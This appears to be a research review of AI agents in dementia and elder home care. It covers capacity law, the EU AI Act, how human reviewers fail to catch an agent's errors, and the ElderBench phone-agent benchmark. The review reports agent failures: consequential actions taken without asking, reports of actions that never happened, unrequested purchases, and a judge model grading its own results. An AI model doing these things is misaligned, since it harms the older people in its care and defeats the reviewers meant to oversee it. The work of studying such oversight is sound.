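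The interview guide contained themes resembling the five mechanisms. The researchers say they did not use these themes as codes in the analysis, but the guide probably influenced what people talked about. Also, most of the systems gave information, exercises or reminders and did not run errands, so the study can only suggest how people would react to an agent that spends money.

It would be better to attach each safeguard to a decision than to give the agent the "mild" and "severe" modes that the study might suggest. Two people with the same diagnosis can differ in what they are able to decide, so those modes would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Ruth could change reminder times alone, have help with a new prescription, and have a nurse involved before anyone stopped her blood thinner.

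### When an agent should step forward

Safeguards may also have to change as a person declines. The 2025 study *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* collected reactions to short illustrated stories from 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and from nine pairs of an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. In one story, an agent locks the front door when a man who has wandered off before tries to leave, and then messages his wife. In another, a woman plays down a driving mistake to her son, and the agent mentions two more.

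The healthy participants mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did what they told it. Many feared that adopting one would make them more likely to develop dementia. Those with memory problems hoped for a more active agent that would notice mistakes they had missed, take part in family discussions and argue for their wishes when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman thought her legal papers should give the agent a role in how she would live her last days.

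The researchers suggest that an agent could begin as a tool, then become a coach and later an advocate. For the caregiver, it would change from a tool to an adviser.

Participants imagined an agent that already knew their habits and preferences, but it could learn these only by living with them before their memory failed, when most of them did not want one. The researchers propose introducing agents earlier for practical jobs such as paying bills or coordinating a family's schedules, and letting them learn in the background until someone needs more help. This would give the agents time to learn, but with some loss of privacy. A woman who accepts an agent at 60 to organise lifts has not obviously agreed that it may use 20 years of observations to argue about her care at 80.

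Under the law of England and Wales, the agent could not have the formal role that the 70-year-old woman imagined, because an attorney for health and welfare must be an individual aged 18 or over. Ruth therefore cannot appoint software. An agent could still keep a dated record of what she has said she wants, as evidence for anyone making a best-interests decision, who must consider her past and present wishes as far as they can find them out.

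The study is a weak basis for deciding when an agent should take on more. It compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a decline. The groups were also not clearly distinct, as seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems and only one person in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Each group saw stories about characters in its own state of health, so the stories may explain some of the difference between the groups.

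Participants with memory problems also disagreed about being reported to their families. Responding to a story about overspending, a 69-year-old man said that if he often made such mistakes, "my children need to know." A 71-year-old woman worried that her children could ask the agent about her driving and it would "rat you out." Her husband attended her session, and others may have been less frank in front of the relative who looks after them.

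### What relatives learn from an agent

An older person may agree to share information and still object to how an agent presents it. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, interviewed two older adults and 12 relatives concerned with an older person's care. They then set up a system in which, for three months, an LLM turned readings from one mother's watch, phone and home sensors into a daily summary for her and her son, who lived elsewhere. Beforehand, the mother had said she was willing to share anything in the summaries.

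She became less comfortable once she saw the summaries. One kind described her as having "remained mostly sedentary" and detailed her movements around the kitchen. Each sentence matched the sensor data, but together they made her seem inactive and housebound, when she had been out walking her dog. She worried that her son would get the wrong idea and that her heart-rate readings would alarm him. He told the researchers that occasional low readings at night were nothing to discuss.

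The mother and son kept using the summaries despite her discomfort, with engagement rates of 95.6% for her and 90.0% for him. This was one family, and the researchers adjusted the summaries to suit it through regular conversations that a commercial service would be unlikely to offer. Even so, her discomfort is a good reason to show an older person each kind of report before anyone else sees it. Ruth's dispenser could accurately report "no record of three doses", and Helen could easily read that as "Mum has stopped taking her tablets".

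For *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) held eight workshops, in two series, on how voice assistants might support care at home. Three older adults attended one series, and six family caregivers attended the other. Both groups saw value in automating daily health tasks but thought a voice assistant alone might not meet the complex needs of family care. Their concerns included privacy, trust, transparency, autonomy and whether families could afford the technology.

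Everyone in the workshops already used voice assistants or was interested in using them, so the views of people who would refuse one are missing. Four of the six caregivers also considered themselves older adults and could choose which role to take. An account system that makes each person either "the patient" or "the carer" would suit such families poorly. For example, a 70-year-old woman may approve her husband's prescriptions but want her own test results kept from him.

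### A wish to keep missed doses private

Suppose Ruth told the agent a year ago, soon after her diagnosis, to message Helen whenever the dispenser had no record of two doses in a row. She also gave Helen a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. This week the dispenser has no record of three doses of her blood-pressure medicine. When the agent says it is about to message Helen, Ruth says, "Don't tell her."

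#### Follow the present wish

The best argument for obeying Ruth is that the information is hers and she may be able to decide who receives it. The Mental Capacity Act presumes that she can, and she does not have to give a reason that others find sensible. Similarly, under the General Medical Council's guidance on confidentiality, UK doctors should usually respect a capable adult's refusal to share information, even if it leaves that person, and nobody else, at risk of serious harm. There is also a practical argument that if the agent reports her anyway, Ruth may start emptying the dispenser into the bin, which would make its record worthless.

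The main objection to obeying Ruth is that her wish may rest on a mistake caused by her dementia. If she is certain she took every tablet, she cannot weigh the consequences of keeping the missed ones secret. By obeying her, the agent would treat her wish as a considered choice that she may be unable to make.

#### Follow the earlier instruction

Ruth gave her earlier instruction when she could foresee what might happen, including that she might one day deny anything was wrong. If that denial cancels the instruction, the instruction is useless in the situation she wrote it for. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this kind of control over one's own future as "precedent autonomy". Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, a short paper on AI in planning for future care, write that keeping someone's preferences stable can ease the burden on relatives who later have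 to interpret them.

The objection to following the old instruction is that Ruth may still be able to decide for herself. Helen may have begun to mention care homes since the last report, which Ruth could not have foreseen when she agreed to the messages. If Ruth has capacity for this decision today, her current answer replaces the one she gave last year. If she lacks it, the instruction is strong evidence of what she wanted, but it is not binding because it is not a refusal of treatment.

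The agent might also have to interpret her old words, such as deciding whether "doses" included vitamins. Sim and Choo describe research in which people who tried prototype care-planning agents were wary of any that seemed to refine or reinterpret their stated preferences. The participants asked whether such a system would make *their* decision or the *right* decision.

#### Let a proxy decide

A proxy can find out things that the dispenser and the old instruction don't show. Helen might learn that the tablets make her mother dizzy and that a doctor could change them. Unlike an AI agent, she would also have a legal duty, as an attorney, to act in Ruth's best interests and consider her wishes, and she would be answerable for what she did.

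But Helen, the proxy, is the person Ruth wants to keep the secret from, so asking her whether she should be told would reveal it. Appointing a second attorney would avoid that problem but not a more basic one. A proxy for health and welfare has no authority until Ruth lacks capacity for this decision, and nobody has yet established that she does.

#### Putting the answers in order

Which answer is best depends on why Ruth said it.

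| Ruth's reason | Present wish | Earlier instruction | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows about the missed doses and wants to avoid a quarrel | Respects a decision she can make | Overrides that decision | Has no authority yet |
| She took the tablets from another packet | Prevents a misleading report | Sends a misleading report | Has no authority yet, and might act on a false alarm |
| She does not believe or understand that doses are missing | May leave her at risk because of a mistaken belief | Does what she planned for | May decide, if someone first establishes that she lacks capacity |

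The agent should begin with Ruth's present wish, partly because the law presumes capacity and partly because the agent can still send the message later but cannot take it back once sent. It should hold the message to Helen, show Ruth the record, and ask whether she took the tablets some other way. It could also ask whether she would like to talk to a pharmacist instead.

If Ruth's answers suggest that she doesn't grasp the problem, the agent should pass the question to a nurse or pharmacist she accepted for this purpose when she set it up. The nurse or pharmacist can assess whether she is able to make this particular decision. If she isn't, they can consider whether telling Helen is in Ruth's best interests, weighing both last year's instruction and this week's objection. The earlier instruction and the proxy therefore matter most after the assessment, and the agent should not use either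 to skip it.

This order has weaknesses. Telling the pharmacist is also a disclosure, and Ruth may withdraw her agreement to that too. Many households have no professional who would respond within a day. Missing a dose of some medicines can be dangerous within hours, so Ruth and her doctor would need to agree in advance on a faster route for those.

If the agent normally answers Helen's questions and one day replies, "I can't discuss that," she will guess why. It would protect Ruth better if it sent Helen only the reports Ruth had allowed and never answered questions about Ruth's tablets.

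### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The law on capacity covers who may decide for Ruth, but not how companies should build software that prompts people for decisions. The European Union's AI Act does regulate that, although its rules on human oversight have not yet taken effect. The Act would apply to the agent if the company also sold it in Ireland, but not if the company offered it only in England.

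The main rule on oversight, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

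| Duty | Applies from | Whether it reaches caregiving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Not to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, but only in cases of distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| To support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 | Covers care companies' staff, but not relatives |
| To tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Yes, for most agents that talk to people |
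| Human oversight of high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Only for listed uses, such as prioritising emergency calls |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Only for some regulated products, such as certain medical devices |

So in December 2026, the Act does not yet require human oversight of any caregiving agent.

The protection for vulnerable people is in force but narrow. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply it to systems that exploit a vulnerability with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, where the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that used a man's confusion to sell him one expensive subscription after another could break this rule. An agent that sent Joan to the wrong clinic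 by mistake would not, because it did not exploit her.

The guidelines are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans a year after they took effect. Data protection law, which applies alongside the AI Act, may do more for someone in Ruth's position because it gives special protection to health data such as a record of missed doses.

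Many of these agents will probably fall outside the oversight rules even after 2028. Ordering groceries and booking rides are not on the list of high-risk uses. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used solely for convenience or user assistance, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A medication agent could be high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Home robots that count as machinery will come under separate machinery rules, which the Commission must align with the AI Act by August 2028. A high-risk agent on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

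The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A home-care company using a high-risk agent would have to ensure that the nurses overseeing it have all four. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the AI Act. If Helen sets up the same agent for her mother and approves its actions herself, nobody has a duty under Article 26 to train her.

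## Whether human review catches an agent's mistakes

Even if Helen has the authority to approve her mother's groceries, her approval protects Ruth only if she notices when the order is wrong. Many proposals for giving agents more autonomy rely on the argument that an agent can safely do most of a task alone if a person approves each consequential action, because the person will notice the bad ones and reject them.

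Suppose an agent gets 5% of its actions wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes. Only 0.5% of actions then go ahead wrongly (0.05 × 0.10). If the reviewer catches only 40% of the mistakes, the figure rises to 3%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the reviewer. It assumes that this person:

- is available when the agent asks
- understands the case
- has time to check it
- pays attention
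- can still change the outcome.

### Which reviewers meet these conditions

An older person is often the easiest reviewer to reach because she is at home with the agent, but she may be unable to respond in an emergency, such as after a fall in which she hits her head. Relatives often have jobs that limit when they can respond. Many carers interviewed for *Dementia family carers’ needs and wants for technological solutions* used their phones to check on the person with dementia, but only if their work allowed it. Professionals look after several people at once. *Distant Presence*, a study of care workers who use digital monitoring in dementia care, argues that they need time away from alarms to give patients their full attention.

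Reviewers also differ in what they understand. Joan knows that she wants the eye clinic, but her daughter and nurse may not. She might be a worse judge of an unfamiliar procedure. In a South Korean study of home test kits, *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits*, older users' errors generally came from misunderstanding the steps, and these users tended to repeat or compound their errors. Younger users often caught their own slips. Using a test kit is only an analogy for reviewing an agent's work, but a reviewer who misunderstands a procedure could approve the same mistake every time.

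Relatives and professionals can lack the context they need to review an agent's decisions. One carer in the dementia interviews found sensor data hard to interpret when more than one person was at home. According to *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, using such data well depended on knowing the person's routines well. A nurse who visits monthly may not know them well enough, though she might spot a dangerous dose that Helen would approve.

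Professionals have the least time to review each request. If a nurse oversaw the agents of 120 people, and each agent sent two requests a day, spending one minute on each would take four hours a day. Helen has far fewer requests but may read them between meetings. Ruth has more free time, but she may take longer to read and remember the details.

Finally, a reviewer may notice a mistake but be unable to correct it. Joan can cancel a car but not take back a message. Helen, at work in another city, cannot lift her mother off the floor. A nurse may lack the login or the legal authority to stop an agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. In the telepresence experiment, more than half of the drivers did take over from the robot, but they were watching it at the time.

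### Why attention fades

Automation complacency means checking a system less closely because it usually works. After 40 correct grocery orders, Helen may approve the next one without opening it. Approval fatigue means no longer reading requests after answering too many. By the tenth prompt of an afternoon, she may tap "yes" just to make the prompts stop.

Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what is going on. If an agent has spent three days dealing with a pharmacy, Helen may read its final request carefully and still not realise that the pharmacy has changed the brand. Sending her fewer requests would relieve the fatigue but could make this problem worse, because she would see less of the task.

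In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise an agent. Thirty-six participants aged 19 to 35 used one to write short computer programs. Some programs contained a silent defect, a mistake that still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

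Reviewers who knew the subject better resolved more defects. Self-described beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A care service should therefore choose a medication reviewer for knowledge of medicines over familiarity with the software.

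A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Helen's alarm at a wrong prescription might wear off after the next correct one.

Participants also improved, catching 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three programs had turned out. This feedback may have helped, or they may have improved through practice. Reviewers in care rarely get such feedback, because unnoticed mistakes are never reported back to them.

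#### More information and more prompts

Showing reviewers more of the agent's work does not reliably help them catch its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the agent had added only two.

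The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Joan's agent also followed a reasonable process when it looked up her earlier rides to find a clinic.

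Asking users for approval more often has its own problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users let the agent proceed without prompts, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied how closely they watched agents depending on risk, trust, time and fatigue.

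#### Serious failures that are hard to notice

The October 2026 study *Babysitting AI Agents* looked at what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 Reddit posts and used a language model to find 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds, then asked 73 experienced users to each read examples of five kinds and rate how serious and how noticeable the failures were.

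Users tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Two examples were taking a consequential action without asking and reporting an action that never happened. Approval requests don't prevent the first, because the agent acts without sending one.

The 73 users judged written scenarios, so the study did not measure what they would have noticed in practice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who only thought it plausible, perhaps because people know only about the failures they noticed. Nearly half of all the users worked in software engineering, and only 3% were over 55.

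Reviewers can also fail by doing nothing. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gives no warning. If a broken dispenser sends no alerts for a week, Helen may assume that nothing is wrong.

#### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

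In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's argument that people lose skills they don't practise, and add that people who only approve an agent's work lose track of what it is doing. This is a position paper that reviews research on automation and human oversight and applies it to AI agents. The authors ran no new experiment.

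When an agent improves, its reviewer sees fewer mistakes and can become complacent, which can undo much of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, the agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the reviewer now catches only 40% of mistakes instead of 90%. The share of actions that go ahead wrongly then rises slightly, from 0.5% to 0.6%.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers train an agent on those approvals, it could produce more such summaries and discourage checking even more.

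People may adapt to agents more slowly than they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission partway through a plan that the person must keep in mind. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not rule adaptation out. The improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round suggests that people can learn to check better, though a single session is too short to test whether months of supervision erode a skill. Much of the evidence in the position paper also comes from workplaces, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a daughter who approves a few orders a week.

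### When one alarm in 22 is real

A monitoring agent that reports falls depends on a person's attention even though it asks for no approval. Suppose Ruth has a fall detector that alerts Helen. Ruth falls once every 200 days, the detector catches 95% of falls, and it sends one false alarm every 10 days. Over 200 days, Helen can expect 0.95 real alarms and 20 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

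0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 20) ≈ 4.5%,

or about one in 22.

If every alarm has the same chance of being real, there is a 63% chance that the first ten, spread over about three months, are all false. After ten false alarms, Helen has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. She may finish a meeting before calling her mother, or mute her phone at night.

Hospital staff respond similarly. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* cites studies of intensive care units in which up to 80–90% of alerts required no action, and staff became desensitised and slower to respond to real deterioration. In a children's ward described in *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, false alarms led nurses to ignore the monitors, and researchers saw them change the alarm limits or switch alarms off. Unlike Helen, these staff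 were trained and a short walk from the patient.

A detector that caught every fall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%, because falls are so rare. Cutting false alarms to one every 100 days would raise that share to 32%, if the detector still caught 95% of falls.

### Professionals expect to stay responsible

Families may hope to solve the attention problem by having a professional review the agent's work. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany about agents that could organise appointments, referrals, records and discharges. The participants were fairly comfortable handing over this administrative work, but more worried about tasks that involve clinical judgement.

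The clinicians did not expect to hand over responsibility. One doctor said, "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible." A nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by an AI system's mistake would come to the staff, who would have to deal with the harm even if they had not made the decision.

Many expected the agent to reduce paperwork but add the work of monitoring it, checking what it did, and stepping in when something unusual happens, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload." One nurse feared that staff would never be able to disconnect from work after a shift, because the agent would keep running in the background. The nurse also worried that people would stop questioning a system that usually works.

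The interview participants mostly described expectations, because few such agents were in routine use, and they discussed clinical work rather than agents in people's homes. Their answers still suggest a weakness in relying on a professional as the reviewer, since making a nurse responsible does not give her four extra hours a day and may only determine who is blamed. The participants asked for clear limits on what the system may do, training, explanations of its actions, and a way to intervene when they disagree. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) says that standards for oversight and escalation are still unclear for clinical agents that carry out multistep tasks.

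### Making review work better

Human supervision can help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the path the agent chose, noticed less of the rest of the page, and sometimes missed fast changes. Stopping early is sensible for someone who can easily start again, but it can leave a housebound man without food he needs.

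Fewer and better-timed requests for human review have some experimental support. In a study of 48 people by Zhou and colleagues, checks during a task saved time. In their preliminary study, six of eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. A scheduled request solves that problem. However, the main results concerned speed and preference, and the participants were not a sample of older adults or caregivers.

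**Limits agreed in advance** should reduce the number of decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such limits with 113 US adults who did not work in software. The study was open to people aged 18 to 90. Participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

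Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model checks first | Rules set in advance |
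|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Of the three groups, the participants who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they often said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Yet all three groups reported similar levels of control, so a family's feeling of being in charge is poor evidence that its review works.

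An unrequested action is not always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Advance limits can still help, since the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention. Ruth may therefore gain more from one firm limit, such as a ban on sending her test results to anyone, than from a long list of things the agent must ask her about.

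In the same experiment, the AI model checking the agent's actions sent all seven unrequested ones to participants for approval, along with three of the 11 requested ones. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Having software block the flagged actions outright would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped three actions the user needed. In a separate test, Yan found that software for sorting an agent's tools into categories failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

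The detector could ask Ruth "Are you all right?" before it alerts Helen. Suppose this removes 80% of the false alarms, but Ruth says she is fine after 10% of the falls the detector picks up. About 18% of the alarms Helen receives would then be real, up from 4.5%, but she would hear about only 86% of falls instead of 95%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much faster Helen responds.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. A care company could do this with its staff in a training system. Planting a false medication request in Ruth's home would be a bad idea because she might act on it.

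**Reversible actions** give the reviewer a second chance to correct a mistake, but only if someone notices it before the undo period ends. Joan could have cancelled her car at any time before Thursday, but she had no reason to. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether they could undo an action, but their preference does not show that an undo period prevents harm.

**A named backup reviewer** helps most when the first reviewer is unavailable. In *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, a randomised trial of home monitoring, alerts went to an authorised recipient, such as a caregiver, who was key to putting the system into use. A service that relies on one caregiver has no one to review alerts when that person is ill or on a plane.

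*Effect of a Smart Clothes–Assisted Care System for Persons Living With Dementia* comes closest to testing human review as a backup. People with dementia wore a sensor vest for six months while home care nurses monitored the data and advised their relatives. The study aimed to ease the relatives' burden and did not test whether the nurses caught mistakes made by software. It was neither randomised nor blinded.

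A backup can also weaken review if Helen and a nurse receive the same alert and each leaves it to the other. The nurse should therefore get the alert only if Helen has not accepted the task within a few minutes. The nurse would need to know in advance that Ruth takes out her hearing aids at night and who nearby has a key.

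## Evaluating an agent and choosing its level

Because reviewers miss so many mistakes, a family or care service needs to know four things before deciding how much an agent may do alone: whether it completes the task, whether it stops where it should, whether the person remains in control, and whether care improves.

An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Mary's doctor has told her to eat less salt, and she has told her grocery agent to ask before substituting anything. The shop has no low-salt stock cubes, so the agent buys ordinary ones without asking.

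| Question | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it complete the task? | The groceries arrived on time | Pass |
| Does it stop where it should? | It did not ask about the stock cubes | Fail |
| Does Mary remain in control? | A message listed the swap, and she knew how to return the cubes | Pass |
| Does care improve? | Her daughter saves an hour a week, but nobody has checked how much salt Mary eats | Unknown |

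Researchers sometimes test one thing and draw a conclusion about another. *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur, Gellman and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI-based medicine dispenser in a clinic with 35 pairs, each made up of a caregiver and a person with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. After a demonstration, every pair got the device to dispense vitamin C tablets at least once, though nobody swallowed them. The first attempt took an average of 1 minute 41 seconds. This is fair evidence that people can operate the dispenser. The paper also concludes that it "reduces caregiver workload", but the study did not measure workload in anyone's home, and caregivers said only that such a system could reduce their stress.

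### ElderBench: phone tasks in older people's words

ElderBench tests whether agents complete tasks, using requests from older people. Zhan and colleagues asked 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 what they did on their phones and what they would like an agent to do, without giving them sample requests to copy. The researchers kept 249 of the 251 requests they collected, covering 20 Android apps.

Only 18% of the requests were clear and explicit. Another 38% left out a detail the agent needed, 19% were indirect, 13% contained an ambiguous reference such as "Screenshot this page", and 12% contained hesitations or corrections. The requests averaged 16 characters, compared with 88 in MobileWorld, a test of phone agents that has no indirect or ambiguous requests. Part of that gap is due to MobileWorld's more complicated tasks. Zhan and colleagues did not collect requests from younger people, who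 may also say "this" and "that" to their phones. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the vagueness is due to age.

#### Live and recorded tests

The agent attempted 130 tasks in 15 apps on a simulated Android phone. It had up to 25 steps and two minutes per task. It received a new screenshot after each action, so if it pressed the wrong button, it could see the result and try another route.

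The other 119 tasks used five apps for payments, messages, rides, shopping and travel, where live testing would have raised privacy problems or given unstable results. People carried out each task on a real phone, often by several routes, and the researchers combined their recordings into a map of acceptable steps. An agent passed only if each of its actions matched a step on the map and it reached the end, so an agent that found a valid route nobody had recorded would fail.

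In the live tests, the AI model Qwen3-VL-Flash judged success from the final screenshot, some earlier ones and a record of which screen was open. The researchers checked its verdicts on one agent, AutoGLM, and agreed with 93% of them (nine disagreements in 130 tasks). They reported no such check for the other agents. Qwen3-VL-Flash was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own results, though its low score gives no sign that it graded them leniently.

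| Model or agent | All 249 tasks | Live (130) | Recorded (119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 50% | 70% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 47% | 76% | 16% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 45% | 68% | 20% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 41% | 51% | 31% |
| AutoGLM | 37% | 52% | 20% |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 33% | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 44% | 14% |
| GLM-4.6V | 23% | 34% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 23% | 40% | 4% |

Gemini-3-Flash came first on the recorded test with 124 of the 249 tasks, just under half. Small gaps in the live scores mean little. Qwen3-VL-Plus beat Gemini-3-Flash by eight live tasks, and about that many of the judge's decisions were disputed for AutoGLM alone. Every system scored lower on the recorded test than on the live one, but the tasks, apps and rules all differed, so the lower scores do not show that payments and rides are harder for agents than other tasks.

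The scores are also out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because ElderBench has no results for newer models. Several of the tested systems were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results on wording will probably stay useful longer than the ranking.

#### What happened when researchers reworded the requests

Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, direct instructions and ran two of the systems on both versions. AutoGLM completed 37 tasks with the original wording and 61 with the new wording. Qwen3-VL-Flash went from 23 to 46. The tasks and the phone's starting state stayed the same, so these large improvements came from the wording.

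How older people speak may not explain the whole gain, since AutoGLM also improved from five successes to nine on the 18 requests that were already clear. Rewriting may also have added information. Replacing "this" with the name of a button requires knowing which button the person meant, and an agent that received only the original request would have had to work that out or ask. AutoGLM still failed 39 of the 100 tasks after the rewrite.

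The researchers also examined all 63 of AutoGLM's failures in the live tests. In 36, it misunderstood the request or kept trying to do something the phone did not allow. For example, it treated a complaint about low sound as a question to answer instead of turning up the volume. In 21, it lost track of a task with several steps. It pressed the wrong place or produced a faulty action in only two, so bigger buttons or better visual recognition would have prevented few of these failures.

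### Why a useful question earns no credit

Each ElderBench task consists of one instruction, after which the agent can tap, swipe, type or go back. It cannot ask the user a question, so if it stops to find out whether "the sound" means the ringtone or the video, it fails the task.

On ElderBench, a correct guess earns one point, while a wrong guess or a clarifying question earns none. A developer who wanted a high score would therefore train the agent to guess every time, even though Zhan and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification before acting on an uncertain request. They tested agents on single instructions partly because most phone agents worked that way and partly because the people they interviewed tended to make separate requests.

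A better test would include a simulated user who can answer. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, each question costs *k* and a wrong action costs *H*. If the answer settles the matter, asking earns 1 − *k*, while guessing earns *q* − (1 − *q*) × *H* on average. Asking is then the better choice when

(1 − *q*) × (1 + *H*) > *k*.

With *k* = 0.1 and *H* = 2, an agent that is 60% sure should ask, because it would expect 0.9 points from asking and −0.2 from guessing. Once it is more than about 97% sure, it should act without asking. These values are invented, and a tester would set *H* much higher for making a payment than for changing the volume.

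Mobile-Bench-v2, which Zhan and colleagues describe, tests whether agents ask when details are missing. Its vague requests are complete requests with details deleted, so they lack the natural speech of ElderBench's. A test for caregiving agents could use natural speech and also check whether agents ask for missing details.

An evaluation should also include tasks the agent should not finish, such as a purchase that needs approval, as Medda and Gong did in their scripted cases. Testers need to count unnecessary stops as well as missed ones, because otherwise an agent that asked permission for everything would get a perfect score for stopping.

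### An's proposed questions about autonomy

Software tests cannot show whether an older person feels in control. An proposes adapting existing questionnaires, including one on autonomy at work, and suggests an item for each of the four dimensions of personal autonomy.

| Dimension | What the item would ask | A difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Whether users feel they can direct the flow of the conversation | Mary could steer the conversation without knowing what the agent bought |
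| Control | Whether users can change the agent's settings and responses | People may say yes without ever having tried |
| Goals | Whether users feel the agent supports their health goals | An agent can be helpful and still bossy |
| Social responsibility | Whether users are aware of, and comfortable with, the wider social and ethical implications | Someone may be aware and uncomfortable, so one answer cannot cover both |

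These are topics for questions, not a finished questionnaire, and An reports no validation. Researchers would first ask older people, including people with memory problems, to explain each item in their own words. Those with memory problems may be unsure which occasion a question refers to. Researchers would then need to check that people whose situation has not changed give similar answers a week or two later, and that the items measure four separate dimensions rather than just general satisfaction.

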